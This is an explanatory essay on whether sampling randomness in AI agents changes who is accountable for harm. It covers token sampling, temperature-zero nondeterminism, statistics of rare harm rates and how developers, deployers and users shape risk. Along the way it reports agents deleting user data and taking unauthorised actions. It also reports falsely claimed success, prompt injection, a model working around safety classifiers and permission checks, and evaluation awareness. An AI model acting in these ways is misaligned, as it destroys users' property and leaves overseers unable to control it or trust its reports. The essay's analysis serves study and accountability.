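# Does sampling randomness in AI agents change who is accountable for harmful actions?

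## How chance enters an AI agent's actions, and what accountability means

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by using a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to choose each action. The agent runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and then chooses what to do next. Most agents choose their actions partly at random, so if two people tell the same agent to clean up a disk, it may do the job properly for one and delete data the other needed.

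Judges and philosophers have long dealt with chance, such as whether a careless driver hits a child or finds the road empty. An AI agent is a newer kind of case because it makes random choices as part of its normal operation, thousands of times in a single task. Anyone assigning responsibility for damage done by an agent needs to know where the chance came from and which kind of responsibility is at stake. The word "accountable" covers several kinds.

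In an invented case, a developer trains a language model and supplies it to other companies. One of them, the deployer, builds the model into an agent, gives it tools and permissions, and offers it to users. Two users, firms A and B, have the same kinds of files in the same places on their disks, and both enter the same prompt asking the agent to free disk space. At firm B, the agent deletes only temporary files. At firm A, it deletes the customer records, causing a $50,000 loss. Only chance explains the difference. The agent deletes customer records in 1 run in 1,000, which is its harm rate. A run is one complete attempt at the task, from the prompt to the last action. The deployer could have added a confirmation step, in which the agent waits for a person's approval before deleting anything. This would have cut the harm rate to 1 in 10,000 at a cost of $2 a run, but the deployer left it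 out.

In late 2025, Antigravity, Google's tool for writing software with an AI agent, deleted the contents of a user's entire D drive. The user had only asked the agent to clear a project's cache, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized*. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), describes the user as a photographer from Greece and the loss as irreversible. We can't tell from one incident how often the same request would wipe the drive. It might happen every time or once in 10,000 runs, and those two possibilities call for very different judgments of the people involved.

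### From scores to a random draw

A language model reads and writes text in chunks called tokens. OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, a page of its developer documentation, puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word. To produce the next token, the model takes all the text so far, including the prompt, its own earlier output and the results of earlier commands, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, known as logits, can be any numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

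$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z is a token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable when raised and less probable when lowered. The program then picks one token at random according to these probabilities. This step is usually called sampling, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes it as a weighted random choice.

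Suppose the agent has written all of a delete command except the folder's name. The model gives "cache" a score of 5 and "customers" a score of 2, and all other candidates score too low to matter. At temperature T, the probability of "customers" depends only on the gap of 3 between the two scores and equals 1/(1 + e^(3/T)).

| Temperature | Probability of "customers" | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 1 in 400 |
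| 1 | 4.7% | 1 in 21 |
| 2 | 18% | 1 in 5 or 6 |

The program takes a number between 0 and 1 from a random number generator. At temperature 1, a number below 0.047 gives "customers" and anything above it gives "cache". Until that draw, the run that destroys the records and the run that does not are identical, including the scores the model computed. Halving the temperature makes "customers" about nineteen times less likely without changing the model.

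A random number generator is an ordinary program. It starts from a number, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. In principle, an investigator who has the seed, the prompt and the model could therefore replay every random draw in a bad run.

### How one draw redirects a whole run

Every token the program draws joins the text from which the model computes the next set of scores, so an early draw can alter everything after it. A story that begins "Billy woke up in a" goes differently if the next word is "hotel" than if it is "spaceship". *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and tests how much single tokens affect the outcome. The researchers had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, answer a question. They then went through the answer token by token, swapped in the likely alternatives, and had the model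 finish the answer many times from each one. At some tokens the likely final answer changed abruptly, although the researchers had expected most swaps to change only the wording. For one quiz question, the correct name was the most likely answer until token 34, where the probability shifted sharply to a wrong one. Some of the tokens where such shifts occurred were as minor as a punctuation mark.

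The effect grows in an agent because a different word can lead to a different command, which brings back different information. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of agents repairing software for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, with ten runs per task for each combination of model, agent program and temperature. With one model at temperature 1, the median point at which two runs diverged was the fifth token.

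They also closely followed one pair of runs in which the task was to change a component of Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Both runs produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run went straight to one file, later inserted its patch in the wrong place, and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place, and solved the task.

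One agent in the study solved 34.4% of its tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time. So for more than a third of the tasks, a verdict on the agent depended on which run someone looked at. These were open models well behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages will not carry over to newer agents, but newer agents' results can still vary between runs for the same reason.

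Chance can also enter at the last step. *Divergent Paths* (2026) had agents examine simulated patients, then resampled the diagnosis from the same examination record. In 17 to 34% of runs, depending on the model, some diagnoses drawn from the same record were right and others were wrong.

An agent's actions often vary more in their details than in their general shape. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared 1,140 runs by six models. The agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order (an average consistency of 0.87 out of 1) but were less consistent in the arguments they gave those tools (0.69). Arguments are the details a tool needs to act, such as a search term or a folder name. The variation in arguments had no significant effect on success across tasks such as scheduling and looking up data, but in a delete command, the folder name determines what is deleted.

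The figure of 1 in 1,000 is the total probability of all the ways a run can end in the deletion, so it need not come from a single random draw just beforehand. At firm A, the decisive draw may have been a harmless-looking word in the agent's first few lines.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but does not guarantee identical outputs. The program takes the highest-scoring token every time, a method called greedy decoding, so "customers" can no longer be chosen over "cache". But the two Django runs that diverged at token 94 were both running at temperature zero. Anthropic, another developer, warns customers in its documentation, *Method*, that even at 0.0 results "will not be fully deterministic".

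*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the clearest demonstration that the same prompt can produce different outputs at temperature zero. The company gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

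The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the sum. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1. A server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. That size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. The resulting differences are tiny, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that they matter when the two top scores are nearly equal, because a change in the last digit can then change which is higher. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and" and continues with "eggs" on one run and "butter" on the next.

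Batch size can change a model's output, but it doesn't always. In a small test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt produced a different text from token 58 on when it ran in a batch with seven copies of itself, but batches of 32 and 128 gave the same text as running it alone. The test did not measure how often such changes occur. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy outputs also differ with the type and number of chips, and that calculating with more digits almost removes the differences. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 of its Feynman texts came out identical. In a separate speed test, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. Companies therefore accept much of the variation that remains at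 temperature zero in exchange for speed.

Rounding also matters at ordinary temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it noticeably shifts token probabilities that lie between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly changes those near 0 or 1. A busy server will therefore barely raise the chance of a one-in-a-thousand token, but it may still change the outcome of an evenly balanced choice early in the run and lead the agent to a more dangerous course of action.

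Even a perfectly repeatable agent could be unsafe. If "customers" had the higher score, greedy decoding would delete the records in every run. Temperature zero can also make an agent worse at its job. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero, while another did about equally well at a low temperature and at zero.

The last source of variation lies outside the model altogether. A file has changed since yesterday, or a website answers late. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) points out that small differences in what tools return can send an agent down a different path even under deterministic decoding. An investigator who wants to replay a run has to hold all of these things still:

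| Source of variation | What differs between runs | At temperature zero | What a replay requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The random numbers that pick the tokens | Disappears | The seed and the settings |
| Hardware and serving | Rounding, which depends on the chips and the server's load | Remains | The same chips, software and batches |
| Environment | Files, web pages and other tool results | Remains | A copy of everything the tools returned |

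Few investigators will have everything in the last column. Where OpenAI lets customers fix a seed, it promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, and it supplies a code, the system fingerprint, that can reveal changes to its systems between runs. Microsoft offers a seed setting on a "best effort" basis and warns that longer outputs are generally less repeatable, which is a problem for agents because their runs are long. The setting may also be disappearing. A user on OpenAI's forum notes in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that one interface marks it as deprecated and a newer one lacks it. Some models no longer let customers set the temperature either; OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, lists Claude Opus 4.7 as one that ignores it. If nobody can replay the harmful run, the practical alternative is to repeat the task many times and count how often the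 damage recurs.

### One outcome and the range of possible outcomes

This kind of counting fits poorly with how lawyers usually reason. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, argue that legal writing about machine learning focuses on individual outcomes and the error rates of particular models, while machine learning produces distributions of possible outcomes, some more likely than others. Their main example is a credit score. A company that runs the same training code several times, on different samples of its data, gets slightly different models, which may give the same applicant different scores. The applicant's score therefore depends on both the code and which of the possible models the company ended up with. One model may give two applicants clearly different scores while another gives them the same score, and someone who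 examines only the model in use would not discover this.

They also cite experiments in which another group of researchers trained models repeatedly with the same procedure, data and seed, and measures of the models' fairness still varied by up to 12.6%. In some instances one model met a US legal threshold for fairness and another, trained the same way, did not.

The randomness in these examples comes from training. Cooper and co-authors treat a finished model as deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Sampling breaks that assumption, and their argument then applies again to the finished agent, because each run is a draw from the agent's own distribution of possible runs. This randomness is in one way easier to investigate, since running an agent a thousand times takes far less computing than training a thousand models.

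They also distinguish non-deterministic processes, in which the same inputs can produce different outputs, from the subset that are stochastic, whose outcomes probability theory can describe. Sampling is stochastic because the program draws from probabilities it has just computed. Server load and the state of files on a disk need not follow any known probabilities, so a frequency measured in March may not hold in June. This limits what such counts can prove, and the deployer's 1 in 1,000 applies only to the stated conditions. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, connects this kind of variation to the legal idea of arbitrariness, which bears on whether a process treats people fairly, whatever the result.

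Firm A lost its customer records, while the other firm got what it asked for. Seen as draws from a distribution, though, the two cases are the same, because the same companies made the same decisions and exposed both firms to the same 1-in-1,000 chance of losing their records. The objection to considering only the distribution is that firm A lost all of its records, and a court that looked only at the small risk it had faced would leave it to bear the whole $50,000 loss. Cooper and colleagues think the two views complement each other, and they do not ask courts to stop looking at individual outcomes. How much weight each view should get depends on what one wants to hold somebody accountable for.

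### Four senses of accountability

Scholars have divided the concept in several ways. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes four senses of responsibility from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being liable to legal sanction, and being morally responsible. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites the public administration scholar Melvin Dubnick, who lists answerability, blameworthiness, liability and attributability. For damage by an AI agent, it helps to distinguish senses of accountability by their consequences for the person held to account, which also gives four.

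Moral blame is the judgment that someone acted wrongly. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the philosopher Joel Feinberg's analysis, on which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. It is an old problem, known as moral luck, whether the deployer deserves more blame for firm A's run than for firm B's.

Criminal guilt exposes a person or company to punishment by the state. It requires conduct that the law forbids and, for most serious crimes, a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustified risk.

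The duty to compensate determines who bears firm A's $50,000 loss. It often depends on negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. Under strict liability it does not depend on fault, so a company can owe the full sum without having done anything blameworthy.

The duty to explain and correct is the least familiar of the four. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues take it from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator, a court, a journalist or the injured party. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct and answer questions, and it may face sanctions. This duty can arise without any loss. If firm B learned what had happened to firm A, it would have good reason to demand that the deployer explain the incident and repair the agent, even though firm B's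 own files are intact.

A deployer can be accountable in one sense and not in another. If it tested its agent thoroughly and had no way of knowing about the deletions, it might owe firm A compensation under a strict liability rule but deserve no blame. A deployer that knew the harm rate and did not disclose it might deserve blame for how it treated firm B, even though firm B has no loss to claim for.

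The agent cannot be accountable in any of these senses. It can cause harm, as a faulty brake can, but Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. They also argue that it is not a moral agent, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. People blame the machine anyway. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how software makers dismissed errors as unavoidable "bugs" and how people used the computer as a scapegoat. Randomness can support both excuses, because a bad draw sounds like something nobody could have prevented and like something the agent did on its own. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists newer ways of shifting accountability, including disclaimers, terms of service and design choices, and adds that users may attribute agency to a system that behaves like a human. The Antigravity agent apologised for wiping the drive and suggested recovery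 software. It had no money to pay for the loss and no authority to change the product, so the user had to look to the people and companies behind it for both remedies.

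## Measuring how often the agent would cause the harm

To estimate an agent's harm rate, an investigator recreates the conditions of the accident, runs the task many times, counts the harmful runs and states how uncertain the result is.

### Rebuilding the conditions

For the two firms' agent, the investigator would copy firm A's disk, swap in dummy customer records, and set up the agent with the same model version, temperature, tools and permissions. The prompt must match firm A's word for word. After each run, a script checks whether the records are still there and restores the disk so that every run starts from the same state. The investigator should also decide in advance what counts as harm, including whether moving the records to a backup folder does. Someone who decides this after seeing the results can push the rate in either direction.

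Small changes to the set-up can greatly change how an agent behaves. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) examined agents that complete a harmless task but also do things the user never authorised. When the researchers removed only the declaration of what the user consented to, the rate of such behaviour in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. An investigator who tidied up firm A's prompt, or added a sentence about which files to leave alone, might therefore measure a very different risk from the one firm A ran.

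The script has to check the disk directly because an agent's account of what it did is unreliable. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, compared five agents' closing messages with the files those agents produced on 97 professional tasks. They confirmed false claims of success on 17 tasks for Claude Opus 5, the best of the five, and on 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the worst, although about half of Sonnet's were milder overstatements. When they repeated tasks, they excluded runs that failed because a server was down or credit had run out, since those failures are not evidence about the agent.

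### Counting and stating the uncertainty

Each run either destroys the records or leaves them intact, like a toss of a heavily weighted coin. If k of n runs end in harm, the estimated harm rate and its standard error (the typical size of the estimate's chance error) are

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Statisticians call this the binomial model. It assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of harm.

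The agent deletes customer records in 1 run in 1,000, so an investigator who does 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of seeing no deletions. With 10,000 runs the expected count is 10, which is enough for a rough estimate. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this same case to illustrate how noisy such counts are. Ten harmful results in 10,000 runs give an estimate of 1 in 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. The method used to compute this interval captures the true rate in at least 95% of such investigations. A report that gives only the estimate of 1 in 1,000 omits this nearly fourfold range.

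The investigator will often see no harm in any run. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. A rate that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to reconcile with the clean record. The borderline rate is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation, called the rule of three, is slightly too high for very small samples, so the table gives exact values.

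| Runs, all without harm | Harm rate the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

After 300 clean runs, an agent's rate could still be ten times that of the two firms' agent. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. If each run lasts ten minutes, that is 500 hours of agent time, although the investigator can run many copies at once. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 from testing alone, a deployer would need about 30,000 clean runs.

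Small samples are still enough to answer some questions. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt real incidents and ran them again. In one, an outside tool's description changed after the user had approved the tool. Harm followed in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval system checked only the tool's name, and in none of 16 when, at every call, it checked a code computed from the full description. These runs are enough to show that the second check helped, but the harm rate with that check in place could still be as high as 17%.

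The investigator should leave the original accident out of the count. It came to attention because it ended badly, so including it would bias the estimated rate upward. The accident does prove that the rate was above zero under the original conditions.

### From one run to thousands

The chance of at least one harmful run in n runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For the two firms' agent, with and without the confirmation step that the deployer left out, this gives:

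| Runs | Without the step (1 in 1,000) | With the step (1 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 63% |

Firm A ran the task once and faced a very small risk. A deployer whose customers run it 10,000 times should expect about ten of those runs to destroy someone's records, and can be nearly certain of at least one. The confirmation step would cut the expected number to one. Both descriptions of the risk are correct, so a dispute over whether the accident was "unlikely" may depend on whether people are considering one run or all 10,000.

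The formula fails when the chance of harm differs between cases. VentureBeat reported an example from the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. It concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack an agent. In one setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would pass 98% by the 20th. The most likely explanation is that attacks succeeded quickly in some test cases and almost never in others, even after many attempts, so the 17.8% average describes neither group.

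### What repeated runs have shown

Many safety tests give a model each prompt only once. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how misleading that can be by giving 876 harmful requests to each of four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters) under 20 settings (four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five seeds at each). Another model judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or complied. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the prompts got different verdicts under different settings.

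Some of this variation comes from the "partly complied" category. When Larsen scored answers only as safe or unsafe, the average share of prompts that changed verdict fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on whether partial answers counted as safe or unsafe. When only the seed varied, 5 to 12% of prompts changed verdict at temperature 0, compared with 13 to 24% at temperature 1. The models tested are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models are as unstable.

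Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt, because in a test on one model, the majority verdict of three samples matched the majority verdict of all 20 about 95% of the time. This is good advice for learning what a model usually does, but it helps little with rare harm, since a prompt can produce 20 safe answers and still have a harm rate of 14%.

Studies of agents have the same limitation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on web research and customer service tasks, with the temperature at zero wherever the developer allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run, and two years of new models had brought only small gains in reliability. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) found similar inconsistency in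 agents that operate a desktop computer. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten.

Newer models also vary from run to run. Sediqin and colleagues looked at five runs per task on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first recorded run, but it failed 21 of those at least once in the five runs.

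All of these numbers count ordinary failures along with dangerous ones, so none of them is a harm rate. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of each task as (2p−1)², where p is the share of successful runs, so a task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 and an even split scores 0. The two firms' agent leaves the customer records intact in 99.9% of runs, which gives it a nearly perfect score of 0.996 even though it destroys records about once in every thousand runs. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

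### Estimating harms too rare to count

Rarer harms take more runs to count, so researchers have looked for shortcuts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the problem to estimating the accident rate of commercial aircraft and describes the work on language models as still at an early stage.

In the earlier *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used a test on about a thousand prompts to estimate how likely the worst prompt among a hundred thousand is to produce a harmful output. Each prompt has its own probability of producing that output, and most of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The researchers measured this probability, p, for every test prompt and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). When they plotted the ten highest scores against the logarithm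 of the share of prompts that score at least as high, the points lay roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts more likely to produce the harmful output than any in the test.

One test of this method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst case among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. In a broader comparison across several models and test sizes, the share was 72%, and the forecast was too low in 34% of cases. A factor of ten is a wide margin in a lawsuit, where it could be the difference between a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The method also assumes that customers' prompts resemble the test prompts. Most of the experiments tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but leaves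 out the same instructions worded differently.

Angell and colleagues measured how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to a given prompt. From each of five small open models, they sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always took the highest-scoring token. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five on this test, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

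They then got similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples by a method called importance sampling. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, which produces harmful answers far more often. They sample from that version and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\,\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}$$

Here hᵢ is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not, and the fraction is the answer's probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose an unsafe version of the two firms' agent deletes the records in 250 of 500 runs, and each of those 250 runs is 500 times more probable under the unsafe version than under the real one. Each deletion then counts as 1/500, so the deletions add up to 0.5, and dividing by 500 runs gives an estimated rate of 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. With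 ordinary counting, 500 runs of the real agent would most likely have included no deletions.

Few investigators can use this method today. It requires the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private, so the developer would have to do the work or grant access. Angell and colleagues tested the method on single answers by models that don't reason at length before answering. They describe how to extend it to longer exchanges, but the correction then becomes a product of many fractions, which can make the estimate unstable. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls adapting such simulation techniques to language models an open challenge and proposes a way to bound the probability of rare harms.

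The right method depends on who needs the measurement. An investigator of firm A's loss has one prompt and one disk, and can rerun the agent and count how often it causes the harm. An insurer that covers all of the deployer's customers cares about prompts nobody has written yet, so the kind of forecasting Jones and colleagues developed suits it better.

### Rates that developers publish

Developers now publish some figures themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, and very rare cases of it launching further agents with permission checks switched off. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one model response, and an agent may produce a hundred in a run. If each had an independent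 1 in 10,000 chance of an incident, about 1% of such runs would contain one. The published figure is an upper limit, so the real share could be much lower, but the figure excludes any incidents the monitoring missed.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed a test of destructive actions 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The lowest of these rates is still eight times that of the two firms' agent, though the test scenarios may be more or less likely to lead to destructive actions than the task of freeing disk space.

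OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison helps in choosing between the two models, but without the number of flags it doesn't give a harm rate. In another test, which gave models difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. By the rule of three, a 0% result is stronger evidence when it comes from more runs. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The company also says that error rates on its deliberately difficult safety tests don't represent ordinary use.

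A court could use such figures as background evidence about a model. They can't replace a test of the deployer's agent, because the deployer chose that agent's tools, permissions and instructions.

### How an estimate goes wrong

The developer may have retired or changed the model since it caused the harm. If a retired model ran only on the developer's servers, outsiders can no longer test it. A developer can also change a model without changing its name. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions and may differ from those it published at launch. If firm A's accident happened in March and the investigator tests in September, the investigator should ask the developer which version was running on each date and whether it still has the March version.

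The environment also changes, sometimes in ways that look trivial. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues altered the appearance of the computer environment without affecting the task, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Changes in wording can have far larger effects. Angell and colleagues generated 25 ordinary rewrites of each harmful request. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most dangerous rewrite. The rate for firm A's prompt therefore may not hold for a customer who asks for the same thing in other words.

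If the rebuilt disk is full of obviously fake records, the agent may recognise that it is in a test. Models sometimes do this, and OpenAI lists such "evaluation awareness" among the limits of its own alignment results. If the agent is more careful in tests than in real use, the estimate of how often it would cause the harm will be too low.

Judging the runs is easy when the harm is a deleted file. For harms such as bad advice or a leaked secret, investigators often use another model as the judge, and when the harm is rare, its false alarms can outnumber the real cases. If a judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless runs, an agent with a true harm rate of 0.1% will appear to have a rate of about 0.6%. Larsen measured this kind of noise using pairs of answers that were identical to the last character. One judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different verdicts on 0.44% of the pairs from one model and 3.61%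 of those from another. A person can read every flagged run and remove the false alarms, but that won't find the harmful runs the judge missed.

To find failures, some studies concentrate their runs where failures are most likely. The raw share of harmful runs in such a search would overstate the risk in ordinary use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is different from estimating its probability. *SNARE* (2026) audited coding agents over 10,000 runs and directed many of them towards the scenarios that most often led to unauthorised actions. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) likewise uses the results of a few early runs to decide which prompts to run more times.

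An average can also hide a few very unstable prompts. In Larsen's closer analysis of one model, 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, while none of the requests about self-harm were. For an agent, this can change the explanation of an accident. Suppose the deployer tests a mixture of customers' disks and finds deletions in 1 run in 1,000. Every customer may face that same small risk, or one customer in 1,000 may have an unusual folder layout that leads to deletion every time. In the second case, that customer's loss was certain and had nothing to do with sampling. Running the agent repeatedly on firm A's disk would show which explanation applies.

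Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the general version of this point. The variance of an average over M tasks is

$$\frac{\tau^2 + \overline{\sigma^2}}{M}$$

where τ² measures how much the true rates differ between tasks and the second term is the average run-to-run noise within a task. Repeating each task more often shrinks the noise but leaves τ² untouched. Only testing more tasks reduces that part, and even this fails if the tasks are unrepresentative of what customers do.

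Finally, a measured rate itself varies by chance. Sediqin and colleagues ran two rounds of tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same configuration, running each task five times per round. In the first round, results varied between passing, partly passing and failing on 25% of 87 tasks. In the second, which used 50 of those tasks, results varied on 46%. They reported both figures, but a party to a lawsuit that repeated its tests could be tempted to report only the more favorable one, so a court should ask how many rounds the party ran.

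### What a harm rate can establish

Repeated tests can show whether an accident reflected a standing tendency or was a rare event. If an investigator rebuilt the Antigravity user's computer and the agent wiped the drive in 28 of 30 runs, even a brief test before release would probably have exposed the danger. A lower rate can also be a standing tendency. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks, and at that rate ten test runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing the behaviour. If 3,000 runs all ended well, the accident was either rare or caused by something the investigator failed to rebuild, and the count alone can't show which.

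The measured rate also depends on where in the run the counting starts. *Claude Code*, another page of the same outside summary, reports that Anthropic took records of Claude Code sessions containing a destructive action and had models continue from shortly before it. Claude Opus 4.6 took a destructive action again in roughly 40% of cases. So the damage was often still avoidable at that late stage, even in sessions selected because they had gone wrong. But the 40% applies only to runs that have already reached that point, and presenting it as the chance a customer faces when entering a prompt would be a serious mistake.

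The rate doesn't show who is to blame. A rate of 1 in 1,000 could result from how the developer trained the model, the deployer's decision to let the agent delete files unsupervised, or a vague prompt. The rate also doesn't show what anyone knew. The investigator's 10,000 runs would give the same rate whether the deployer had measured it before release and kept quiet or had never tested the agent.

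## Finding out whose choices raised or lowered the risk

Several companies' decisions combine to produce a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and most of those decisions come long before the run that goes wrong. An investigator can trace each one to whoever made it. To see what a decision affected, it helps to split a lasting loss into stages. The agent has to issue the deletion, nothing may stop it, and nobody may be able to restore the data:

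$$P(\text{lasting loss}) = P(\text{command}) \times P(\text{not stopped}\mid\text{command}) \times P(\text{not restored}\mid\text{deletion})$$

Training, the prompt and the sampling settings mainly affect the first factor. Permissions and confirmation steps affect the second, and backups affect the third. The harm rate is the product of the first two. In the two firms' case, nothing could block the command before it reached the disk, so the second factor was 1. The confirmation step would have lowered it to 1 in 10, presumably because people would still have approved some wrong deletions. If any factor is zero, the loss can't happen, regardless of the random draws.

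### Training and testing the model

The developer decides how readily a model takes drastic action. For example, Anthropic's results on destructive actions improved greatly from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview. Deployers and users can choose among models, but they can't make this kind of change.

Developers also train models to ask before acting. OpenAI's customer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model makes fewer unrequested edits when asked only to diagnose a problem.

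The developer also chooses what to test before release, but testing the finished agent falls to the deployer.

### Who controls the sampling settings

Developers used to let most customers set the temperature for each request, but the leading developers have largely removed that option. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave the setting out of requests to these models, its newest, and says some values produce an error. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many companies' models, lists any value other than the default as an error for the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1.

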